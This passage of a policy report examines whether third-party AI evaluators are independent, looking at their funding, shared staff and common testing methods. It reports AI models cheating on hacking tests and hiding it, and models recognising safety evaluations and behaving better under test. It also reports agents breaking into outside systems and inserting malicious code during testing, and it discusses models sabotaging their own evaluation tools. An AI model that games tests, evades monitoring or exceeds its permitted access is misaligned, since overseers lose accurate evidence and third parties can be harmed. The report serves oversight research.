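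Kalkar and colleagues also worry that policymakers are getting used to evaluation on developers' terms. They consider the field vulnerable to capture by industry and by people with a particular view of which risks matter, because most evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies. They work in AI evaluation themselves and may benefit from a broader market, but their worry is consistent with the agreements of 2026, in which developers chose their evaluators and, in OpenAI's case, set the limits of the work.

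### The case for relying on a few skilled evaluators

Defenders of a concentrated market can argue that few organisations are good enough to do this work. An evaluator has to understand how models are trained, recognise when a model is only pretending to behave, and keep valuable secrets. A government that spread the work widely for independence might get several reports that missed the danger.

Suppose an excellent evaluator misses 20% of serious dangers, and three governments all rely on it. All three will miss the same 20%. If each government instead used its own weaker evaluator, which missed 50%, all three would miss the same danger only 12.5% of the time, provided the misses were independent. But if half of each evaluator's misses came from a shared cause, such as records the developer kept from everyone, all three would miss about 28% of serious dangers. Weaker evaluators are therefore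 a good replacement for one excellent evaluator only if they have different sources of information.

That comparison assumes one warning is enough to make governments act. Weak evaluators may also raise more false alarms, which would give developers a reason to ignore them. Governments could avoid the choice by keeping the excellent evaluator and adding one that uses different methods, though they would have to pay for both.

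An organisation that works with several developers can also notice patterns that each developer would miss. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony in September on agent risks across the industry. Using the same evaluator everywhere should make results easier to compare, too, but so far METR has given up part of this benefit by trying not to invite comparisons between the four companies in its spring study. A government that wants comparable results would have to negotiate for the right to publish them or require publication by law.

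Common standards could make the work of several evaluators more comparable. METR helped to launch the AI Evaluator Forum, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and Transluce will use the forum's AEF-1 standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Such standards make it easier to see which evaluator had less access, without requiring everyone to use the same tests.

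Developers have a practical reason to prefer few evaluators, since each organisation that holds their secrets could leak them. But an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is a more attractive target. METR disclosed in August that it had had two notable security incidents earlier in the year, including the theft of an access key for public models. A more serious breach at an evaluator that works with many developers could lead all of them to restrict its access at once, leaving every government that relied on it without its reports.

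## The shared pool of experts and who pays to train them

Adding evaluators does little for independence if they all come from the same small group of people. Specialists in the safety of advanced AI often move between developers, private evaluators, charities and governments, and many entered the field through programmes that a few donors pay for. Two institutes can operate under separate laws and budgets and still employ people who trained together, have friends at the company they are testing, and hope to work there one day.

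### Careers that cross the field

Many careers in AI safety begin with a fellowship, which pays a newcomer to do research under an experienced supervisor. GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy, took on 11 new Research Scholars, and three former ones moved into more permanent jobs there, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. One of the new scholars, Aidan Homewood, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how outsiders should assess the leading AI companies. Its many other authors include METR's president and staff of Apollo Research, so a newcomer can work alongside the field's best-known evaluators quite early.

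The same person can later move through every part of the field. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, who has advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, held a research fellowship at Georgetown University, and run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which directs donors' money. Hedley now heads Guidelight, one of the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Ajeya Cotra led the technical AI safety programme at one of the field's largest funders before joining METR (Patel, 2026, *Ajeya Cotra*).

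Several senior people at the government institutes have worked for AI companies before or after their government jobs. Jade Leung worked at GovAI and then led governance work at OpenAI before becoming UK AISI's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit from which METR grew, and became head of safety at the US institute in 2024. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that he had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation by September 2026. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, took a job at Anthropic in 2025.

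The EU AI Office is a partial exception. Lucilla Sioli, who led it when it opened in 2024, had spent most of her career at the European Commission. But the office pays METR for advice on loss of control, so some of its expertise comes from the same pool.

A handful of prominent careers can't show how common such moves are. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) measured the movement of AI workers in three major markets, counting a move whenever someone's consecutive jobs were at firms with different parent companies. Because it covers moves between firms, it doesn't measure how often developers' employees join oversight bodies or how often they go back. Researchers could adapt the method to institutes and evaluators, but no such count seems to exist yet, so claims that such moves are unusually common in AI rest on examples.

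### How large the pool is

Estimates of the pool's size depend heavily on who counts as a member. AI assurance means checking whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* reports that Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, thinks the whole field probably employs fewer people than the American body that oversees company auditors, which has about 800 staff. Yet *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 500 companies offer AI assurance in Britain alone, about 80 of them specialists.

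The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they describe different things. Many assurance companies check ordinary products, such as software that sorts job applications, or sell tools that help businesses follow the rules. Far fewer people can tell whether an unreleased model is hiding its abilities. An institute hiring for that work has to choose from those few, though it could recruit from the wider assurance industry for other tasks.

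*Going pro?*, a joint paper by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, examines whether AI assurance could become a profession like accounting. It draws on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, who agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each is needed and even about what the work consists of. Those with a background in finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a precise procedure with defined consequences, while others used it loosely because clients understood it.

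Groves and colleagues found no coherent set of activities behind the term "AI assurance". That is inconvenient for anyone buying an audit, but it also means the wider field has not yet settled on one way of thinking. Their fifteen interviews are too few to measure how deep the disagreements are.

Turning assurance into a profession could make testers more independent of developers. An accountant who signs false accounts risks losing the right to practise for any company, whereas AI testers have no comparable licence. But if every tester had to pass the same course, they would learn the same methods and the same mistakes. Groves and colleagues recommend certificates with separate tracks for different specialisms, which would avoid some of this overlap. Their interviewees couldn't agree on who should award the certificates. The choice matters because the awarding body would influence every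 institute that hires the people it certifies.

A large supply of auditors would not help much if they all examined the wrong things. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed system could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, or protect companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but apparently covers too little to change employers' behaviour much.

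Miranda Bogen, who worked on both papers, used to lead responsible AI work at Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Her organisation also belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum. So some criticism of the evaluation system comes from within the pool of experts, and having worked for a developer evidently doesn't prevent it.

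### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the field's largest charitable funder. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that it has spent about $336 million on AI safety since 2017, or 30 to 40% of the funding the essay tracked. That implies a tracked total of roughly $840 million to $1.1 billion.

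The estimate covers AI safety as a whole, so it doesn't give the funder's share of any particular fellowship or evaluator. The share would be smaller if the estimate counted developers' spending on their own safety teams, or everything that governments spend on testing, as safety work. Coefficient Giving's $336 million over nine or ten years averages less than $40 million a year, while UK AISI's budget is now about $80 million a year. Coefficient Giving's annual spending has grown, so the gap may be narrower than this average suggests.

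The influence of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is visible in its grants. It has funded GovAI, Apollo Research, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so it has funded both a developer and an organisation that now evaluates that developer.

Open Philanthropy also paid for some of the tests that governments used. It lists three sets of test tasks from its grant programme that the British and American institutes used when they examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. The institutes had their own public budgets, but without this private funding they might have had fewer tests or needed to rely more on developers' own.

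*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, the most systematic study of the money behind evaluations, examined 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. It matched 519 evaluations to the organisations that ran them and their funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' system cards, and developers helped to fund some of these evaluators. A small group of charities, companies and governments supplied much of the money, and funding was more concentrated than random allocation would have produced.

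The mapping includes only relationships that evaluators and funders disclose, and it counts a quick test the same as a month of work. About two-thirds of the evaluations came from the developers themselves, so concentrated charitable funding is only part of the problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the funding of independent assessors brittle and warns that small assessors can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. If a charity stopped funding an assessor, developers would be among the most likely to replace it.

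#### Money from developers and their staff

Developers also contribute to at least one government-run research fund. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canada's institute and several charities. The fund supports outside researchers, and UK AISI doesn't rely on it to pay its testers. Still, Anthropic could be partly funding some academics who might later advise governments on its models.

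Donations from developers' employees are harder to trace. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but an employee can give to a charity that passes the money on. *ea as a moloch nobody chose* argues that donors who share friends, advisers and a financial interest in Anthropic's success will tend to fund the same things without agreeing to. It presents this as a prediction that later grants could test, and acknowledges that government programmes and older foundations, such as MacArthur and Hewlett, could dilute the effect if their funding grows fast enough.

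### The dispute over effective altruism

Much of the argument about these careers and grants concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members consider a catastrophe caused by AI one of the world's most important problems. Coefficient Giving and many of the people it has funded have close ties to the movement.

Critics say that members of one school of thought have trained the experts, paid the evaluators and placed their people in several governments. Bak-Coleman writes that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities set up supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Moskovitz, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust oil industry monitors with similar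 backing.

Bak-Coleman's evidence is a map of connections, made with extensive help from AI and not meant to be complete. A connection on the map doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman says the concern is the overall structure, not individual motives. The standard in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is similar: whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less.

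Some of the pressure comes from people with their own interests. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. An executive who dislikes an evaluator's findings may find it convenient to question its independence, and an administration that wants lighter rules has a reason to distrust people who warn of catastrophe. The complaint could still be right, but these interests are a reason to ask who the critics want to replace the evaluators.

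Defenders answer that these funders often support rules that developers dislike. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The governor vetoed it. The sponsorship is good evidence against the idea that the network simply serves the industry. It is weaker evidence that the network doesn't serve Anthropic, because a rule can burden the industry as a whole and still suit one company. Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism of any major developer, and it cautiously supported the bill after amendments.

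Another defence is that nobody else was willing to pay. When Open Philanthropy began making large grants in this area, governments had no AI institutes and few other foundations took the subject seriously. Without the grants, the institutes might have found hardly any outside experts to hire in 2023. This explains how the concentration arose, but it is a weaker reason to keep it now that governments fund their own institutes.

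Defenders also say shared training doesn't create a shared interest. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well placed to evaluate its models. Financial regulators hire bankers for the same reason. People in the field also disagree a good deal. Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, opposes a central American regulator. Some of the evaluators' harshest critics share their fear of an AI catastrophe but think testing distracts from passing laws.

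Evaluators are mainly accused either of wanting to please developers, which would lead them to understate the dangers of AI, or of being committed to a theory of catastrophe, which would lead them to overstate those dangers. METR's finding in November that Anthropic was progressing faster than it had said counts against the first accusation, but people who expect AI to accelerate would also have predicted it. METR's finding in July 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools is more informative, because both developers and believers in fast progress would dislike it.

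### Reluctance to criticise an employer

METR has acknowledged that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some developers' staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the disclosure and praises METR's candour, but argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audit would have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks that, by that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

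Applying the accountants' rule to whole organisations might leave nobody qualified to do the work. It would be easier to apply to individuals, since METR could assign someone with a close friend at Anthropic to Google instead. This works less well when a team has only six people, or when most of the organisation has such friendships.

Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano. METR replied that Christiano joined the OpenAI foundation's board only after the investigation had ended, which addresses the most serious version of the complaint. An outsider still has to consider the relationship and has no good way to judge how much it matters.

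The prospect of a job at a company may bias evaluators more than a past job there. Former employees can resent a company as easily as feel loyal to it, but a harsh report can lose someone an offer they want. Bak-Coleman (2026) found in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that METR's study of Anthropic's research speed included one evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks, but it could still correctly answer "No" to the employment question on the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 checklist, because that question covers only staff who work for the developer at the same time.

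The question also doesn't cover recent jobs. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's spring report on four developers, including OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that either person influenced a conclusion, and in the Anthropic case METR contradicted the company.

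The prospect of a job at a developer is most dangerous to a network of institutes when one developer is far ahead of the others in pay or prestige, because the network's testers may then all want to work there. Suppose ten institutes each have one lead tester, who would soften a report only about the developer they hope to join. If a third of such testers prefer each of three developers, and they choose independently, the chance that all ten favour one particular developer is about 1 in 59,000. If one company pays so well that 80% of testers want to work there, the chance that all ten do is about 11%.

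Some organisations depend less on developers. In the discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, the safety group that investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, wrote that losing the group's official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its survival. Redwood can do much of its research without those relationships. An angry developer is also unlikely to be able to shut down a government institute, but the institute's staff may still want to work for a developer.

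### Beliefs that everyone shares

People who have never taken a developer's money can still overlook the same dangers as everyone else in their field. Such a field is like a monoculture, where one disease can destroy the entire crop. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the world of advanced AI development "deeply insular" and says that its assumptions about safety come from one culturally similar group. It notes that this world lacks people trained in subjects such as cognitive science and developmental psychology. This describes developers, but institutes that recruit from them may import the same assumptions.

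The most criticised assumption in AI testing is that catastrophes matter most. Kalkar and colleagues object that current plans for independent verification concentrate on catastrophic risks from the leading models and neglect harms from ordinary organisations' use of AI. Ten institutes might all test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, while none checks whether a housing agency's software treats applicants unfairly. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that "You cannot code for a world you don't understand", and they point out that someone who has studied discrimination in housing may know better which test to run.

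Conflict-of-interest rules don't help here because there may be no conflict to declare. Hiring from other disciplines is more likely to work, and so is having someone other than the testers choose which risks to test for. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the second approach, but it moves the problem to whoever chooses the risks. If legislators in several states take advice from the same experts, they will choose similar risks too.

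Experts can also agree because they are right. Before July 2026, many outsiders thought the people preparing for AI agents to break out of their testing environments were eccentric, and then OpenAI's agents broke out. An institute that had avoided this school of thought for the sake of variety might have been less ready. But a group can be right about the general danger and still share blind spots about the details. Cotra, who had worked on AI risk for years at both a funder and an evaluator, at first badly underestimated the scale of the attack.

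Outsiders can't easily tell whether a belief spread because the evidence for it was good or because fellowships selected people who already held it. If experts from other backgrounds reached the same view after seeing the same evidence, that would be a useful sign that the evidence was good, but governments would first have to employ some of those experts.

### If one funder withdraws

The field lost a large donor without warning in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had given heavily to effective altruist causes. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the collapse ended about $32 million a year in AI safety grants and left the remaining funding more concentrated. Coefficient Giving has itself publicly appealed for more funders to enter the field.

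The damage from another withdrawal would depend on how the money is spread. Suppose ten organisations each spend $10 million a year and one donor provides 35% of the total. If it gives each organisation $3.5 million, its departure would force all ten to cut about a third of their spending, but most could probably survive. If it instead funds three entirely and half of a fourth, three would close, one would shrink, and six would be unaffected. Spreading the grants evenly makes closures less likely, but it gives all ten organisations a reason to worry about what the donor thinks.

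A donor can influence people without threatening to withdraw funding. Researchers who know that a foundation prefers work on loss of control may write their next proposal on that topic. This is more worrying if the foundation has personal links to a developer. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic. He no longer runs the foundation, so the link doesn't give Anthropic control of its grants, but it makes it harder to persuade outsiders that the funder and the developer are separate.

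Government institutes have some protection because taxpayers pay their staff. UK AISI would not have to dismiss its testers if Coefficient Giving stopped making grants. But if GovAI and similar programmes had to take fewer fellows, fewer qualified people would apply for jobs at the institutes a year or two later. The institutes would then have to recruit more of their staff directly from developers.

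## Shared testing methods and the errors they have in common

Two institutes with separate staff, funders and agreements with a developer can still report the same wrong result if they run the same test. If both use questions that leaked into the model's training data, or a grading program that misses dangerous answers, hiring better people won't make their results independent.

### What institutes share

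To test a language model, an institute needs a set of tasks, software that gives the model the tasks and records its answers, and a way to grade those answers. UK AISI offers a toolkit for this called Inspect, and Singapore has a similar one called Moonshot. Both come with many public tests, so a new institute can easily end up running the same ones as everybody else. In June 2026, AISI released more of the software behind its own evaluations.

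A bug in shared software could affect every institute that uses it, but somebody will probably notice a bug that crashes a test or garbles its records. Worn-out questions are harder to spot. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, present a simple formula for how well a question distinguishes between leading models:

usefulness = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right or wrong does not distinguish between models. The last term, z, measures, from 0 to 1, how far the question has leaked into training data or become predictable to developers, and a question that has leaked completely is useless at any difficulty.

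As models improve, only the hardest questions still distinguish between them. Few experts can write such questions, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises faster and faster as models get better. Institutes therefore have good reason to pool their questions, but a leak would then inflate all their results at once.

### The Network's July 2026 guidance

The Network's best-practice document advises third-party evaluators to decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, choose existing tests that measure it, work out how to get the model's best performance, run the tests and then look for faults. It builds on earlier guidance from NIST. It does not cover how to write new tests, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task.

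Much of the advice should prevent ordinary mistakes. For example, an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until a model does well may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. Evaluators should tune their prompts on about 70 to 80% of the questions and hold back the rest for the final score. They should also keep full records, read the model's answers instead of relying on averages, and state whether the model's safeguards were on.

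Under the guidance, evaluators comparing models should always grade them by the same criteria, but may need different prompts for different models. Institutes that follow this advice could still differ in how they prompt a model, but they are more likely to share mistakes in grading.

Evaluators are also advised to check that their early results roughly match the developer's published scores or other evaluations, and to investigate any large difference, because a company that runs a model on its servers may accidentally supply a degraded version. This is a sensible way to catch a technical fault, but it could tie institutes' results to developers' own. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeds at 20% of hacking tasks, and two institutes get 45% and 22%. The institute that got 45% will search its work for errors, while the other may not, even if 45% is right.

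The Network has not settled whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. Nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a model has recognised a test when its output doesn't mention it. According to AISI, members have published on related problems. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI products instead of the models inside them, and Canada's wrote about which details evaluators should publish and which they should withhold to prevent misuse. The Network plans to focus on AI agents next.

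### Who ran the joint tests

The Network's members have also tested models together. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the three joint exercises the Network has published: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. They recorded what each of the ten members did in each exercise, which gave 29 records because the United States skipped the third.

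The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the language tests, Singapore ran the models in all ten languages on its own platform, wrote the instructions for the people marking the answers, and led the analysis. Some other members also ran models. Australia carried out independent tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests or variations of them in the third.

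There is no record of Kenya or Canada running models in any exercise. Canada translated and marked answers in Cantonese and Farsi and wrote the analysis for both languages. Kenya did similar work in Kiswahili, and in the third exercise it also wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other member outside the leading pair (Singapore and the United Kingdom) contributed new tasks. But according to the exercise's reports, the lead ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own tools.

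A report from ten institutes may therefore contain far fewer than ten independent measurements. If Singapore's platform had handled the models' answers badly, that one fault could have made the results wrong in all ten languages. Members that only marked answers might have noticed nonsense in their own language, but they could not have checked whether a different setup gave a different result.

Automated grading in the third exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice the grader's mistakes had little power to correct them, because no Indian institute belongs to the Network and Kenya, the only African member, had no documented control over the grader.

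Adan and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their records. "Not documented" means only that the published reports do not mention something, and those reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work. Canada and Kenya may have chosen to specialise in languages. The records also don't show that the division of work caused the grading problems, since language models often do worse in languages with less training data, whoever is in charge. The records don't cover tests that members ran outside these exercises, so an institute that ran no models here could have tested many on its own.

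### Graders that make the same mistakes

Checking thousands of long answers by hand is slow, so evaluators often have another language model grade them against a list of criteria. If institutes used different models as graders, one might catch what another missed, but only if the models made different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. If a question has three wrong options and the models choose among them at random, they will agree a third of the time. The study found that models' errors were substantially correlated, especially between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. Accurate models also had more similar errors than weak ones, so an institute that picks the best available graders may end up with graders that make the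 same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues' measure looks only at shared mistakes, because two good models will naturally agree on many correct answers. Goel and colleagues' (2025) measure also corrects for accuracy, but it counts agreement on correct answers and accounts for each model's confidence. Kim and colleagues note as a weakness that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models may agree on those for reasons that have little to do with a shared flaw.

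A later paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even more overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so all 15 were wrong on about one question in 60. If the models had erred independently, each on 30% of the questions, all 15 would have been wrong on about one question in 70 million.

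These models were answering legal questions, not grading answers about weapons or hacking, so the numbers may not apply to graders, but the mechanism probably does. If a grader makes the same error as the model it is grading, it will mark a wrong answer as right, and a second grader that makes that error too will make the result look more reliable than it is. The graders can make the same error without communicating, as the student programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

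Tests sometimes mark models wrong for correct answers because the answer key contains mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice problems and found 160 that every model got wrong according to the key. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong answers to each problem, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one problem, all 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer, and on six others, 36 models did. Flaws in the test explained some of this agreement. Ten institutes using the same answer key would all have marked the models down because of its mistakes.

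The Network's guidance suggests using several graders or sets of criteria, and checking the graders against people on a representative sample. The human check is more likely to catch errors that all the graders share, but the sample has to include the cases where they are weak. Suppose a grader is right about 95% of English answers and 70% of Kiswahili ones. If 5% of the sample is in Kiswahili and the rest is in English, the grader will agree with people almost 94% of the time overall, and an institute that looks only at that figure will miss the grader's weakness in Kiswahili.

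### Models that cheat on tests

Models that find a shortcut can also fool graders. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated system. Every model the institute examined for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a computer outside the task. The models often failed to admit this when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

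If several institutes use a test with the same loophole, they may all overestimate the hacking ability of a model that cheats. This could be a serious problem for evaluators working in a hurry. UK AISI reads the records of its published evaluations by hand to rule out successful cheating, but cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

UK AISI used a language model as a monitor to look for cheating, improved it several times and checked it against examples people had found. It still treats the figures as a minimum, because the monitor may miss some attempts. If other institutes copied the monitor, they would probably miss many of the same attempts.

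Models now help build tests as well. IAPS points out that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems for their own evaluations. A model could in principle sabotage the tools used to test it in order to pass, and institutes that borrowed those tools would then get unreliable results too.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could mislead every institute at once. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment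 evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reported the figure.

The risk is that Mythos 5.2 might behave differently when it suspects a test, though the 96% does not show that it did so or that it was certain it was being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks of a certain kind but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of test runs. It would misbehave in only 0.4% of the test runs. An institute that ran the test 100 times would probably see no misbehaviour. Ten such institutes would see about four cases between them, which might be enough to raise the alarm, but their combined estimate of the rate would still be about 25 times too low. If the model suspected a test every time, they would see no cases.

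If more institutes ran similar tests, their combined estimate would be more precise but would keep the same error. Correcting it would require a test the model did not recognise, or evidence from real use. Switching to another company's model wouldn't avoid the problem, because models from different developers and countries recognise tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

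#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on how models act when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to respond appropriately. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

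Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but explaining the test's purpose made a large difference, whose direction depended on whether the explanation was correct. For instance, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in ordinary work. Shared tests could therefore lead every institute to overestimate a model's risk as easily as to underestimate it.

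An informal experiment found the more worrying pattern in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. When a line at the top said the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one very obvious trap, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Still, it shows that a finding about one model may not hold for the next.

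Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they treat a situation as a test. In its own audit, it judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such estimates, institutes don't know how far to adjust their results, and UK AISI and Anthropic will find it harder to settle their dispute over why newer models behave better.

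### The testing incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that agents had acted against real computer systems or real people during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems on four occasions. In a UK AISI test in July, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project.

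A shared design caused some of these incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four of its cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Any other customer that used the partner's tests with the same misconfiguration would have run the same risk.

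In the British incident, by contrast, UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as it usually did in such tests at the time, because real attackers have it too. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Correcting Anthropic's test configuration would not have prevented this incident.

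Anthropic and UK AISI both followed the standard practice of running hacking tests with the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off. A capable agent with a hacking task, no safeguards and a route to the outside world is dangerous no matter who built the test. The danger was greater because models from more than one developer tended to dismiss real people as simulated, as Järviniemi and colleagues found.

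On this evidence, the incidents across the sector seem to result more from a shared hazard than from one shared design, although Anthropic's four cases involved both. The distinction matters because a single repair can fix a faulty test that several organisations use, but each organisation has to protect its own systems from a hazard that comes with capable agents. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that after the incident the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By the start of October it could resume most evaluation work.

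The pause shows another way for institutes to fail together. If an incident at one institute led all of them to stop their riskiest tests, there might be nobody outside the developers testing new models' hacking abilities for a while. That would probably be better than letting agents attack strangers, but a developer could release a dangerous model in the meantime.

Anthropic's investigation also shows how a second look can find what the first missed. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material to share with METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

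### The case for common methods

If two institutes use entirely different tests and reach different conclusions, a government may not be able to tell whether the model changed, one institute made a mistake, or the tests measured different things. Conflicting results are much easier to investigate when both institutes use the same tasks and grading. AISI gives comparability as a main reason for the Network's guidance.

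Common methods also let one institute's discovery help all the others. Suppose every new testing program has a 10% chance of containing a serious bug, and each institute that uses the program has a 20% chance of finding the bug and getting it fixed. If ten institutes each write their own program, each program has an 8% chance of keeping a serious bug. If they all share one program, the chance that it keeps one is only about 1.1%. But in that case all ten institutes are wrong together, which would almost never happen with separate programs.

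Sharing a testing program among more institutes therefore helps mainly to expose mistakes that users can see. Ten institutes are quite likely to notice that a program loses answers or marks an obviously correct one as wrong. But they could all run a test for years without noticing that models recognise it as a test, because good behaviour looks the same whether or not it is genuine.

Small institutes have the most to gain from shared methods. Axios reported in July that rising computing costs and the pace of AI development were putting pressure on the people who test leading models. An institute with a handful of staff could not both build its own version of Inspect and run tests. Kenya was able to contribute tasks on fraud and phishing to an international exercise because other members supplied a system to run them on. Without that system, Kenya might have tested less, and the Network would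 have had fewer tasks about risks that matter in Africa.

Joint exercises could keep these advantages and still produce more independent results. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Kenya could then run its fraud tasks itself, using the common software but its own prompts and graders. The leading institutes could repeat some of the tests as a check. These changes would make exercises slower and more expensive, and a developer would have to give more people access to its model.

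Institutes can share reporting rules more safely than test questions or graders, which influence the result. If they all report their prompts, settings and failed runs in the same way, outsiders can find mistakes more easily. Publishing the questions also gives developers a chance to train on them, so Esposito and Zhang propose combining open procedures with protected questions. This would make leaks less likely, but outsiders would have to trust whoever kept the questions.

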